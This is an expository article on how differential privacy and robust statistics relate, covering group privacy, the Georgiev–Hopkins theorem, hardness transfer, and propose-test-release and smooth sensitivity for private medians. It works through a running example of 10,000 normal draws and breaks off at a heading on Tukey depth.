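# Differential privacy and robust statistics: how each yields the other, and where the equivalence stops

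## What do differential privacy and robust statistics each promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that changing any one person's record barely changes an algorithm's distribution of outputs, so someone who sees the output learns little about that record. Google, Microsoft, Apple and the US Census Bureau use it. Robust statistics studies estimators that stay close to the truth when some of the data are wrong, whether through recording errors, a mistaken model or deliberate tampering.

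Robust statistics and differential privacy developed separately. The statisticians John Tukey and Peter Huber began the systematic study of robustness in the 1960s, and four computer scientists defined differential privacy in 2006. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, stress that the motivations have nothing in common, although both notions describe an algorithm whose output changes little when its input changes slightly. They credit Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, with noticing this similarity.

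A small estimation problem illustrates both ideas. An analyst has 10,000 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and wants to estimate the mean without knowing its true value. The analyst can use the average of the records or their median, here the 5,000th smallest record. On clean data, the average is typically off by 0.01 (1/√n, where n is the number of records) and the median by about 0.0125, a quarter more. Changing one record to a million moves the average by about 100, but moves the median at most to the next record in rank order. Near its centre, the sample has about 4,000 records per unit of length, so neighbouring values are about 0.00025 apart, which is one fiftieth of the median's typical error on clean data.

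### The privacy guarantee

Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one record. (Some texts let neighbours differ by the addition or removal of a record instead, which changes constants and little else.) A randomised algorithm A satisfies (ε,δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set T of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ T] + δ.

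The probabilities are over the algorithm's randomness, with the data held fixed. Pure differential privacy, or ε-DP, is the case δ = 0, while approximate differential privacy allows a positive δ. A smaller ε or δ means a stronger guarantee.

An old survey technique satisfies the pure definition using two coin flips. A respondent who faces an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips the first coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she flips the second coin and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The probability that she says "yes" is then 3/4 if her true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1. The normal example will use ε = 1, which is slightly stricter because it allows a ratio of at most e ≈ 2.72.

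Differential privacy limits how much a person's own record adds to what others can learn, but it does not hide facts about the population. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006), which introduced the definition under the name ε-indistinguishability, discusses a database showing that smoking is associated with heart disease. Anyone who knows that a certain man smokes can then better estimate his risk of heart disease, and the paper does not count this as a privacy violation.

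Cryptographers usually want leakage to vanish faster than any power of n, but ε cannot be that small in a useful algorithm, because it accumulates across records. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.00001, replacing the whole dataset, one record at a time, would change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.1, about 1.1. The algorithm would give nearly the same answers on all data, so it could not estimate anything. Useful values of ε must therefore be at least of the order of 1/n, and in practice they are far larger.

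The slack δ has to be tiny, as an example from Dwork and colleagues shows. Their mechanism picks one of the n records at random and publishes it in full. Changing one record alters the output distribution by only 1/n in total, so the mechanism meets the approximate definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, which is 0.0001 in the normal example. But every run exposes one person's full record, so researchers take δ much smaller than 1/n.

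### Sensitivity and noise

The basic way to make a statistic private is to add enough random noise to hide any one record's effect on it. The global sensitivity Δ of a statistic f is the most that f can change between any two neighbouring datasets. The Laplace mechanism publishes f(S) plus noise drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|/b). This mechanism is ε-differentially private. For neighbours S and S′, the ratio of the densities at an output t is exp(ε(|t − f(S′)| − |t − f(S)|)/Δ). By the triangle inequality, this is at most exp(ε|f(S) − f(S′)|/Δ), which is at most e^ε because f changes by at most Δ.

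Privacy adds negligible error to counts. The number of positive records in the normal sample is about 5,000, with a sampling fluctuation of about 50. One record changes the count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the mechanism adds noise of scale 1.

The average and the median, by contrast, both have unbounded global sensitivity when records can take any real value. Changing one record can move the average by any amount. The median can also move arbitrarily far, but only on an unusual dataset. Suppose 5,000 records equal 0 and the other 5,000 equal some huge number Λ, and take the median to be the 5,000th smallest record. The median is 0, but changing a single 0 to Λ makes it Λ.

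Suppose the analyst knows in advance that all records lie between −10 and 10. The average then has global sensitivity 20/10,000 = 0.002, and the Laplace noise is negligible next to the sampling error. The median's global sensitivity is the whole range, 20, and noise of that scale makes the estimate useless. Global sensitivity, a worst-case measure, is therefore far lower for the average than for the median, even though the median is the robust estimator and the average is fragile.

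| 10,000 standard normal draws | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sampling error | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| Effect of one changed record on this sample | unbounded | about 0.00025 |
| Global sensitivity, records unrestricted | unbounded | unbounded |
| Global sensitivity, records between −10 and 10 | 0.002 | 20 |

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, introduced local sensitivity to private data analysis, a measure that better reflects the median's behaviour. The local sensitivity of f at a dataset S is the most that f can change when one record of S changes. For the median, it is the larger of the two gaps between the middle record and the records ranked just below and just above it, so on the normal sample it is a few ten-thousandths.

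Noise scaled to local sensitivity would add little error, but it is not private, because the amount of noise reveals information about the data. Nissim and colleagues show this with a pair of datasets much like the one above. Suppose 5,001 of the 10,000 records are 0 and the rest are Λ. No single change moves the median, so the local sensitivity is 0, the mechanism adds no noise, and the answer is always exactly 0. In the neighbouring dataset with 5,000 zeros, the local sensitivity is Λ and the noisy answer is almost never 0. An observer who sees a nonzero answer therefore knows which of the two datasets produced it. Nissim and colleagues instead scale the noise to an upper bound on local sensitivity that changes only slightly between neighbouring datasets.

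The exponential mechanism avoids the problem in a different way, and it also works for outputs that are not numbers. The analyst chooses a list of candidate outputs without looking at the data, and a score q(S; t) that measures how good candidate t is for dataset S. The mechanism then draws t with probability proportional to exp(ε·q(S; t)/(2Δ_q)), where Δ_q is the most that one record can change any candidate's score. The 2 is needed because changing one record can change both the weight of t and the sum of all the weights, by which the mechanism divides, each by a factor of at most e^(ε/2).

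For the median, the candidates can be the 20,001 multiples of 0.001 between −10 and 10. Each candidate's score is −|m − 5,000|, where m is the number of records below it. Changing one record changes m by at most 1, so Δ_q = 1, even on the dataset of zeros and Λs. By a standard bound, the chosen candidate's score is within (2Δ_q/ε)(ln 20,001 + ln 20) of the best score with probability at least 95 percent. At ε = 1 this is about 26 records, and the grid adds an error of another record or two. Near the centre of the sample, 28 records span about 0.007, roughly half the sampling error. The median can therefore be both private and accurate at ε = 1, despite its large global sensitivity, because the score measures error in records instead of distance.

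### Contaminated samples

Work on robustness starts from a model of how data are corrupted. In Huber contamination, each record comes from the intended distribution F with probability 1 − η and from an arbitrary distribution H with probability η, so the analyst samples from (1 − η)F + ηH. The bad records can be arbitrarily extreme, but they are drawn independently of the rest of the sample.

Strong contamination drops that restriction. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker, 2021) uses a definition in which an adversary sees an entire clean sample of n records and then replaces up to ηn of them at will.

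The extra power lets a strong adversary move the median further. With η = 1 percent, the adversary picks 100 records from the lower half of the normal sample and makes them enormous. The record that used to rank 5,100th, at about 0.025, is now the 5,000th smallest. Huber contamination also puts about 100 enormous records in the sample, but roughly half of them replace draws that would have fallen above the centre anyway, so the median moves only about half as far.

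The breakdown point of an estimator is the fraction of corrupted records beyond which its error has no bound. One corrupted record can move the average arbitrarily far, even in a sample of 10,000, so the average's breakdown point tends to zero as the sample grows. An adversary must corrupt half the sample to do the same to the median. The breakdown point is a crude summary, though, because an error can be bounded and still be too large for the estimate to be useful. With 40 percent of the records corrupted, the median may be near 1.28 when the true value is 0.

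A finer definition specifies the error as well as the corruption level. Asi and colleagues call an algorithm (η, β, α)-robust for a distribution P if, with probability at least 1 − β over the clean sample and the algorithm's own randomness, its estimate is within α of the true parameter on every dataset that differs from the clean sample in at most ηn records. This is the strong model, because a good sample has to withstand all corruptions of the permitted size. In the normal example with η = 1 percent and β = 5 percent, the adversary adds up to 0.025 of error and sampling adds about the same amount, so the median is robust with α of about 0.05. The average is not robust for any finite α.

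### Why neither guarantee simply is the other

In *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024) define an η-corrupted sample as one that agrees with the clean sample in at least (1 − η)n positions. A neighbouring dataset agrees in n − 1 positions, so it is a corruption of size 1/n. They argue that robustness and privacy are equivalent for estimation problems that are "nice enough", but describe the broader relationship as "more subtle". Four differences account for most of the subtlety.

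A privacy guarantee must hold on every dataset. Dwork and Lei point out that theorems about robustness instead assume the data come from something close to a well-behaved distribution, which makes their claims of insensitivity probabilistic. For example, a normal distribution will never yield 5,000 zeros and 5,000 Λs, so that dataset has no bearing on whether the median is a robust estimator, but it alone is enough to make the median's global sensitivity infinite. The accuracy requirement for a private estimator can be less strict. Asi and colleagues require privacy on all datasets but accuracy only with high probability over samples from P, so the algorithm may answer badly on highly unusual data as long as it remains private.

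Privacy also compares probability distributions, whereas robustness compares distances. The plain sample median is robust, but it is not private for any finite ε at δ = 0 because it has no randomness. It returns one number with probability 1 on one dataset, and on a neighbouring dataset it may return another number, 0.00025 away, with probability 1. The ratio of probabilities is then infinite, even though the two medians are very close. Adding noise turns closeness in distance into closeness in distribution, and the noise needed for a given ε is proportional to the distance. If the median never moved by more than 0.00025 between any two neighbouring datasets, Laplace noise of scale 0.00025 would make it private at ε = 1 with a negligible loss of accuracy.

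Robustness covers changes to more records than differential privacy does. A privacy guarantee weakens by a factor of e^ε for each additional record changed, so it is useful for groups of up to roughly 1/ε records. In a dataset of 10,000 records, that is one record at ε = 1 and a hundred at ε = 0.01. Robust estimators tolerate a constant fraction of bad records however large the sample grows, and the median of 10,000 records still has an error bound when thousands of them are bad. Asi and colleagues therefore match ε-DP with robustness to a corrupted fraction η of about 1/(nε), which is much lower than most work on robust estimation considers.

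Finally, a private algorithm must hide changes among ordinary records. Kothari and colleagues identify this requirement and the worst-case nature of privacy as the reasons robustness does not directly imply privacy. A robust procedure can find and discard outliers, but changing one record from 0.3 to −0.4 creates no outlier, and the definition of robustness lets the estimate change as long as it stays within α of the truth. For example, an artificial estimator could return the sample median and add 0.01 whenever the number of positive records is even. Its error is at most 0.01 worse than the median's, so it is robust. But changing 0.3 to −0.4 adds or removes the extra 0.01, which is forty times the usual gap of 0.00025 between neighbouring records. Noise on the scale of that gap would barely hide the change.

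## Does a private algorithm resist corrupted data automatically?

A private algorithm automatically resists corrupted data, but usually only a few bad records. The number it can tolerate depends on ε and on how rarely the algorithm fails on clean data.

### Group privacy

Group privacy is the guarantee that ε-DP gives for datasets S and S′ that differ in k records. Changing those records one at a time gives a chain of neighbouring datasets, and each step costs a factor of at most e^ε, so for any set T of outputs

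Pr[A(S′) ∈ T] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[A(S) ∈ T].

Robustness follows directly from privacy. If an ε-DP estimator's error exceeds α with probability β on clean data, it does so with probability at most e^(kε)β after an adversary replaces k records. Asi and colleagues state this as a theorem and call it folklore. In their terms, an ε-DP estimator with error α and failure probability β is (η, β/γ, α)-robust for η = ln(1/γ)/(nε), where γ can be any number between 0 and 1. The error bound α stays the same, and only the failure probability grows.

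The adversary may read the whole sample before choosing the replacements, because the inequality holds for every pair of datasets at distance k. But it must choose them without knowing the algorithm's random draws, because the inequality's probabilities are taken over those draws.

Suppose ε = 1 and the algorithm fails on clean data with probability at most β = 10^-6. With ten corrupted records, the bound on the failure probability rises to e^10 · 10^-6, about 2.2 percent. With thirteen it is 44 percent, and with fourteen it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. For the bound to stay below 1 when 1 percent of 10,000 records are corrupted, β must be below e^-100, about 4 · 10^-44. In *Lecture 20* of a course on differential privacy, Brown (2026) calls protection against 1/ε corrupted records "rather weak" by the standards of robust statistics.

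Failure means an error larger than α, so a large enough α can make the failure probability as small as e^-100. For example, with 10,000 normal draws and ε = 1, the exponential mechanism for the median picks a candidate within 2(ln 20,001 + ln(1/β)) ranks of the middle, except with probability β. For β = e^-105, that is only about 230 ranks. With sampling error included at the same level of confidence, the private median is within about 0.25 of the true mean, except with probability roughly e^-105. By group privacy, it is still within 0.25 with probability above 99 percent after an adversary corrupts 100 records.

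A direct calculation gives a much tighter error bound for the median. The 100 corrupted records shift the median by about 0.025, so the total error stays below about 0.07 with the same confidence. The group-privacy bound is looser because it uses no information about the algorithm except ε and β.

### The cap under approximate privacy

Approximate differential privacy adds δ at each step of the chain, and every later step multiplies what has already accumulated by e^ε. After k steps, the failure probability is at most

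e^(kε)β + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = e^(kε)β + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

*Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021) states group privacy with the same additive term. This term does not depend on β, so even for an algorithm that never fails on clean data, it reaches 1 at about ln(1/δ)/ε records (somewhat fewer if ε is small).

| Corrupted records, ε = 1 | β = 10^-6, δ = 0 | β = 10^-6, δ = 10^-6 | β = e^-100, δ = 10^-6 |
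|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.023% | 0.009% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| 13 | 44% | 70% | 26% |
| 14 | void | void | 70% |
| 15 | void | void | void |

An artificial example shows that the cap is a real limit, not just a weakness of the proof. Take a private estimator and add a switch that makes it output nonsense with a probability that depends only on how many records exceed 10. The probability starts at 0 and rises with each such record as fast as (1, 10^-6)-differential privacy allows, so the switch adds only 1 to the estimator's ε and 10^-6 to its δ. The probability reaches 70 percent at 14 records and 100 percent at 28. A standard normal sample of 10,000 practically never contains a record above 10, so the switch does no harm on clean data, but 28 corrupted records above 10 always ruin the estimate.

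Many approximately private algorithms are more robust than this, because the pair (ε,δ) poorly describes how they behave when a group of records changes. Suppose an algorithm publishes a sum with normal noise whose standard deviation is five times the sensitivity, which gives ε of about 0.83 at δ = 10^-6. Suppose it fails when the noise exceeds 4.75 standard deviations in one direction, which has probability 10^-6. Twenty corrupted records can shift the sum by at most four standard deviations, so the failure probability rises to at most about 23 percent. The (ε,δ) formula already gives no useful bound at 17 records. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) makes the same point about Laplace noise. It tracks the whole trade-off between the two kinds of error an observer can make when guessing which dataset produced the output, and its group bound cannot be improved in general.

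Providing the robustness that privacy requires can also take more data or more computation. Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, study an analyst who wants a private version of a program too complicated to analyse. The analyst can only run it on subsets of the data and combine the results. Group privacy implies that t corrupted records, with t of order ln(1/δ)/ε, must not completely change the final answer. At least one subset must therefore avoid all t records, wherever they are. Ignoring constants, for t = 14 the analyst can use 15 separate subsets, each with a fifteenth of the data. If each run uses half the data instead, the number of runs rises to about 2^14, or 16,000. Steinke and Steinke prove that this trade-off is close to the best possible.

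### Algorithms that almost never fail

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, asked when a private algorithm tolerates a constant fraction of corrupted records. Their theorem applies to any task with a set of good outputs for each dataset. If an (ε,δ)-private algorithm gives a good output with probability at least 1 − β, it still does so with high probability when the corrupted fraction is as large as a constant times the smaller of

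ln(1/β)/(εn) and ln(1/δ)/(εn + ln n).

The proof uses the chain argument above but stops early enough that the new failure probability is still a power of β. Under pure privacy, for example, stopping after ln(1/β)/(2ε) records gives a failure probability of √β. For fixed ε, tolerating corruption in a constant fraction of the records requires β and δ to be exponentially small in n. Researchers usually let δ shrink only polynomially in n, so Georgiev and Hopkins concentrate on pure privacy.

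An algorithm's failure probability β can usually be made small by running it many times and taking the median answer. With a private algorithm, each extra run also weakens the privacy guarantee. If each run is ε-DP and fails with probability 1/3, then the median of r runs on the same data fails with probability about e^(−r/18), but the r runs together are only rε-DP. The ratio of ln(1/β) to the total privacy parameter determines how many corrupted records the theorem covers, and it stays at about 1/(18ε) for every r.

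Some algorithms do better than repetition, depending on how ln(1/β) enters the number of samples they need. Georgiev and Hopkins illustrate this with sparse mean estimation, which means estimating a d-dimensional mean with at most s nonzero coordinates from samples with independent noise in every coordinate. Their table of ε-DP algorithms includes two that they adapt or take from earlier work: hypothesis selection, which privately picks the best-fitting distribution from a finite list, and a "peeling" method based on Cai, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *The Cost of Privacy*, which selects large coordinates one after another. R is a bound, known in advance, on the length of the mean vector.

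| Algorithm | Running time | Samples needed, up to logarithms of d and R | Robust by the theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis selection | exponential | (s + ln(1/β))/(αε) + (s + ln(1/β))/α² | yes |
| Subset selection | exponential | (s + ln(1/β))/(α²ε) | yes |
| Sum-of-squares | polynomial | (s² + ln(1/β))/(α²ε) | yes |
| Thresholding | polynomial | s² ln(1/β)/(α²ε) | no |
| Peeling | polynomial | R s^1.5 ln(1/β) · (1/(αε) + 1/α²) | no |

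"Yes" means the algorithm tolerates a corrupted fraction that shrinks only like a power of ln d and ln R. In the rows marked "yes", the sample size adds ln(1/β) to a term for the sparsity. With the sum-of-squares algorithm, doubling n allows β to be as small as e^(−s²), and ln(1/β)/(εn) is then α²/2 for any s. Thresholding multiplies the two terms instead of adding them, so the ratio is α²/s². With s = 100, the guarantee for thresholding covers a corrupted fraction 5,000 times smaller than the guarantee for sum-of-squares. A "no" means only that the theorem gives no useful guarantee, and a direct analysis might still show that the algorithm is robust.

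The condition also holds for some estimators outside the table. Georgiev and Hopkins apply their theorem to two earlier private estimators of a normal mean that measure error relative to the unknown covariance. One had no proof of robustness, and by the theorem its robustness follows from the privacy guarantee alone.

The sum-of-squares algorithm starts at the origin and moves towards the mean in rounds. In each round, the exponential mechanism picks a direction, scoring each one by the number of records beyond a threshold in that direction. One record changes a score by at most 1, however extreme it is. Searching all sparse directions would take exponential time, so the algorithm uses sum-of-squares, a family of semidefinite programs that relax hard polynomial problems into tractable ones. The relaxation searches a larger, convex set of directions, which raises the required sample size from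 order s to order s². The proof holds only when s is at least d^0.4.

Of their two polynomial-time algorithms, Georgiev and Hopkins tested the thresholding algorithm, which runs in linear time but lacks the automatic robustness guarantee. The other algorithm has to solve large semidefinite programs, which makes it harder to run. On synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions and 20 nonzero coordinates, at ε = 0.5, widening the assumed range of each coordinate from [−10, 10] to [−20, 20] doubled the error of peeling and left that of thresholding almost unchanged.

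### Hardness carries over from robust to private estimation

The theorem also implies that if no fast algorithm solves a problem robustly with n samples, then no fast private algorithm with a small enough β solves it with n samples either, because such an algorithm would be robust.

Sparse mean estimation is easy when neither privacy nor robustness is required. Keeping the large coordinates of the sample average takes polynomial time and about s ln d samples. With unlimited time, about the same number suffices for a private and robust estimate at constant ε and α, as long as β is not too small. But Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, give evidence that polynomial-time algorithms need many more samples once an adversary corrupts a fraction η of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the requirement is n ≥ s²η²/α⁴. Georgiev and Hopkins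 put in the fraction that a private algorithm must tolerate, η = ln(1/β)/(εn), and solve for n:

n ≥ (s² ln²(1/β)/(α⁴ε²))^(1/3).

If s = 1,000 and β = e^-1000, with ε and α constant, a fast private algorithm needs at least 10,000 samples and a slow one needs about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Georgiev and Hopkins conjecture a stronger bound, s²/α² + ln(1/β)/(αε), which would raise the fast algorithm's minimum to a million.

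The result applies only if the failure probability β is at most 2^(−ε√n), so it does not rule out a fast private algorithm that needs few samples and fails 1 percent of the time. When β is as small as e^(−s²), the formula gives n of about s², but slow algorithms need that many samples too. Replacing all n records can raise the failure probability by a factor of at most e^(nε), and the algorithm must give a different answer when the data come from a different mean, so n must be at least about ln(1/β)/ε. The result therefore shows a gap between fast and slow algorithms only for β between these extremes, and only under an unproven assumption.

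That assumption is a variant of the planted clique conjecture. In a random graph where each pair of vertices is joined with probability 1/2, someone may have hidden a clique, a set of vertices all joined to one another. The ordinary conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the clique if its size is well below the square root of the number of vertices. The secret-leakage version assumes that detection remains hard even when the algorithm gets a little information about the clique's location, such as a division of the vertices into groups with one clique vertex in each. This is a stronger assumption, and Brennan and Bresler know of no way to derive their result from the ordinary conjecture. They support the stronger assumption by showing that two broad classes of algorithms, low-degree polynomial tests and statistical query algorithms, fail on the leaked version, though other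 kinds of algorithm could still succeed.

Georgiev and Hopkins apply the same argument to other problems, with assumptions of varying strength:

- **Learning parities.** A parity function multiplies together a hidden subset of ±1 inputs. Fast private learners exist, but they need about d ln(1/β)/(εα) examples, whereas slow ones need (d + ln(1/β))/(εα). A fast learner that needed only a constant times ln(1/β)/(εα) examples would tolerate wrong labels, and could then solve an NP-hard problem. Ruling it out requires only the standard assumption that RP ≠ NP, meaning that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all problems in NP.
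- **Estimating a normal mean.** Here the gap is only a factor of about √ln(1/α). It assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm beats a limit that is known for statistical query algorithms.
- **Testing a covariance matrix.** The task is to decide whether normal data have the identity matrix as their covariance or one far from it. Without privacy, order d samples suffice. A private test with β around e^(−εn) needs order d², even with unlimited time. This result needs no hardness assumption, because it rests on a proven lower bound for robust testing.

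Very small failure probabilities also appear in newer hardness results. For example, *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a failure probability β of about e^(−d).

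## How does propose-test-release make a robust estimator private?

A robust estimator has low sensitivity on ordinary data, but not always on unusual data such as the 5,000 zeros and 5,000 Λs. Propose-test-release (PTR), introduced by Dwork and Lei in 2009, privately checks which kind of data the analyst has before deciding how much noise to add. The analyst proposes a bound on how far one record can move the estimate. A private test checks whether the dataset is many changes away from any dataset that violates the bound. If the test passes, the algorithm releases the estimate with noise scaled to the bound. Otherwise it halts without an answer.

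### The interquartile range

Dwork and Lei begin with the interquartile range, the distance between the record a quarter of the way up the ranking and the record three quarters of the way up. It is a robust measure of spread, and for a standard normal distribution it equals 1.349. A sensible amount of noise depends on the unit of measurement, which the algorithm does not know in advance, so they work with logarithms and multiply the answer by a random factor. The steps are:

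1. Compute H, the logarithm of the interquartile range to the base 1 + 1/ln n. For n = 10,000 the base is about 1.109, so one unit of H is a change of about 11 percent.
2. Cut the number line into bins [k, k + 1) between consecutive integers, and find the bin that contains H.
3. Compute A, the smallest number of records that must change for H to leave its bin.
4. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to A. If the result is at most (ln n)² + 1, which is about 86 here, this set of bins gives no answer.
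5. Otherwise, release the interquartile range multiplied by (1 + 1/ln n)^z, where z is a fresh draw of Laplace noise of scale 1/ε.
6. If the first set of bins gave no answer, repeat with bins shifted by half a unit. If that fails too, halt.

The normal sample shows why the second set of bins is necessary. If its interquartile range is exactly 1.349, then H is 2.90, close to the top of the bin [2, 3). That bin ends at an interquartile range of 1.362, and changing about 43 records is enough to reach it, so the first test fails even though nothing is wrong with the data. In the shifted bin [2.5, 3.5), the nearest edge is at 1.294, about 177 changes away, so the second test passes. The released value is typically off by about 10 percent.

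### Privacy on all data, accuracy on typical data

The privacy proof makes no assumption about the data. One record changes A by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε makes the test private. If A is at least 2, every neighbouring dataset has its H in the same bin as the original, so the two values of H differ by less than 1 and the noise in step 5 hides the difference. If A is 1, some neighbour may have a completely different interquartile range, and an answer could expose a record. The algorithm then answers only if the noise in step 4 exceeds (ln n)², which has probability ½ · n^(−ε ln n), or about 7 · 10^-38 at ε = 1.

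Testing a set of bins adds at most ε to the privacy loss, and releasing an answer adds at most another ε. The algorithm tests at most two sets of bins and releases at most one answer, so the whole procedure is (3ε, n^(−ε ln n))-differentially private.

Robustness matters only for accuracy. Dwork and Lei assume that the records are independent draws from a distribution with positive density at its quartiles. With overwhelming probability, the sample quartiles are then within n^(−1/3) of the true ones, and the strips of width n^(−1/3) just beyond them each contain on the order of n^(2/3) records. An adversary has to change about as many records as a strip contains to push a quartile past it, so A grows like n^(2/3). The threshold grows only like (ln n)², so the algorithm almost always answers on large samples.

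If the algorithm used the average of unrestricted records instead of a robust estimator, A would be 1 on every dataset and the algorithm would practically never answer. The median passes on ordinary data and correctly fails on the two neighbouring datasets with 5,000 and 5,001 zeros, where one or two changes move it to Λ. PTR halts on both, so an observer cannot tell them apart. Dwork and Lei see little harm in halting, since high sensitivity may mean that the statistic is not informative for that dataset anyway.

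### The median of 10,000 records

The algorithm for the median first runs the interquartile range algorithm to get a private scale s. It then uses bins of width s/n^(1/3), a threshold of (ln n)² + 2, and Laplace noise whose scale is the bin width divided by ε. It also tries a second set of bins, shifted by half a bin width.

With s = 1.349 and n = 10,000, the bins are about 0.063 wide. At 4,000 records per unit of length, an adversary has to change about 125 records to move the median from the middle of its bin into the next one. The threshold is about 87, so the test passes.

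At this sample size, though, both tests fail for about four in ten positions of the median. In the worst case, the median lies a quarter of a bin width from an edge in both sets of bins, only about 62 changes away. The problem disappears in larger samples. With 100,000 records, the worst position is about 290 changes from an edge, well above the threshold of about 135.

When the algorithm does answer, the noise it adds at ε = 1 has scale 0.063, five times the median's sampling error of 0.0125. That figure assumes ε = 1 in every step, but the full algorithm is only 6ε-private (plus a negligible δ), because it needs a private estimate of the data's scale before it can test the median. For an overall ε of 1, each step gets ε = 1/6 and the noise scale rises to 0.38, thirty times the sampling error.

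Much of this loss comes from the parameters that Dwork and Lei chose. They say they aimed to show feasibility and did not try to optimise the noise. The bin width shrinks like n^(−1/3) and the sampling error like n^(−1/2), so the noise grows relative to the sampling error as n increases. With a million records and ε = 1 per step, the noise is eleven times the sampling error. They mention that bins only slightly wider than n^(−1/2) would also work for large n. The threshold is also much higher than necessary. At ε = 1 per step, a threshold of 87 makes δ extremely small, and about 15 would be enough for δ = 10^-6.

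### Trimmed means and regression

The trimmed mean, which drops a fixed fraction of the records at each end and averages the rest, needs much less noise. Dropping 5 percent at each end of the normal sample leaves 9,000 records that span about 3.3 units, so changing one record moves their average by at most about 3.3/9,000, or 0.0004. Dwork and Lei privately estimate this span with a version of their interquartile range algorithm and multiply the estimate by n^κ, for a small constant κ, in case it is too low. With κ = 1/4, the noise has scale 0.004, less than half the sampling error. The trimmed mean itself needs no bins, because the span limits its sensitivity.

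For linear regression, they give two methods. The simpler one pairs up the records at random, computes the line through each pair, and runs the private median algorithm on the n/2 slopes and again on the n/2 intercepts. Changing one record affects only one pair.

The second method starts from a robust regression estimator, which minimises the sum of |y − x·b|/‖x‖ over the records (x, y), where b holds the coefficients. Dividing by ‖x‖ limits each record's contribution to the gradient of this sum to length 1. To make a different b the minimiser, an adversary must therefore add or delete about as many records as the length of the gradient at that b. The count in the test can then be calculated geometrically, in time of order n³ for two coefficients and n^(p+1) for p coefficients.

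With p coefficients, the privacy guarantee is (2^p + 3p + 1)ε, which is 11ε for two coefficients and 1,055ε for ten. It weakens quickly because each additional coefficient doubles the number of shifted grids.

### How much noise the method itself needs

Avella-Medina and Brunel (2020) removed the bins in *Propose, Test, Release*. Their algorithm directly counts how many records must change to move the estimate by more than a proposed bound B. This count is related to the breakdown point. The algorithm adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the count, halts if the noisy count is at most 1 + ln(2/δ)/ε, and otherwise releases the estimate with Laplace noise of scale B/ε. This procedure is (2ε, δ)-private. If two neighbouring datasets have estimates more than B apart, both have a count of 1, and the test passes with probability below δ.

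For the normal sample with an overall ε of 1 and δ = 10^-6, each step gets ε = 1/2 and the threshold is 30 changes. A bound of B = 0.0125, which corresponds to about 50 records, is large enough for the test to pass on nearly every sample. The release noise then has scale 0.025, which is one-fifteenth of its scale with the 2009 bins but still twice the sampling error.

Propose-test-release adds an extra factor of 1/ε to the privacy error. Because the test is noisy, the estimate must move by at most B even after about ln(1/δ)/ε data points change, although privacy concerns a change to only one. B is therefore proportional to 1/ε, and the release step adds noise proportional to B/ε. The resulting privacy error is of order 1/(ε²n), ignoring logarithms, whereas the best known bounds on the expected error of private mean estimation have 1/(εn). Avella-Medina and Brunel did not know whether the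 extra factor was avoidable in their setting, in which the analyst knows no interval containing the median. A later general method for converting robust estimators into private ones avoids it.

Their main result is a high-probability error bound for finite n, whereas Dwork and Lei had proved only that the estimate converges. The mechanism uses Gaussian noise in both steps, and the leading term of the bound is the ordinary sampling error. To choose B, the analyst must supply a lower bound on the density near the median. For heavy-tailed data, they apply the same mechanism to the median of means, which averages the records in separate blocks and takes the median of the averages. This estimates the mean of any distribution with three finite moments, without requiring prior bounds on the data or the mean.

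Smooth sensitivity is the slowly changing upper bound on local sensitivity to which Nissim and colleagues scaled their noise two years before PTR, without any test. It is the largest value, over all datasets S′, of

e^(−b·d(S,S′)) · LS(S′),

where LS is the local sensitivity, d(S,S′) is the number of records in which the datasets differ, and b is a small constant. Distant datasets count for less, and the value changes by a factor of at most e^b between neighbours. With b = ε/(2 ln(1/δ)), Laplace noise of scale 2/ε times the smooth sensitivity gives (ε,δ)-differential privacy.

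For the normal sample with records between −10 and 10, ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6 give b ≈ 0.036. An adversary who changes k records near the median can open a gap of about (k + 1) · 0.00025 next to it. The discounted gap is largest at k ≈ 27, which gives a smooth sensitivity of 0.0026 and noise of scale 0.005. The noise scale is less than half the sampling error, although it too grows like 1/ε². A dataset with a local sensitivity of 20 is about 5,000 changes away, so its sensitivity is multiplied by about 10^-79.

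| Median of 10,000 normal draws, noise scale | Overall ε = 1 | Overall ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PTR with the bins of 2009 | 0.38 | void (δ near 0.5) |
| PTR by direct count | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| Smooth sensitivity, records between −10 and 10 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Exponential mechanism, same range | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

The first three rows have δ around 10^-6 at ε = 1. The last row has δ = 0 and a typical error of about 2/ε ranks, before rounding to the grid of candidates.

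Smooth sensitivity always gives an answer, but it needs a known range. Avella-Medina and Brunel point out that the median's smooth sensitivity is infinite on unrestricted data. Dwork and Lei object that a single extreme outlier can make the noise enormous even when the local sensitivity is 0. Computing smooth sensitivity is also NP-hard for some functions, although Nissim and colleagues have efficient algorithms for the median and several others.

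### Tukey depth

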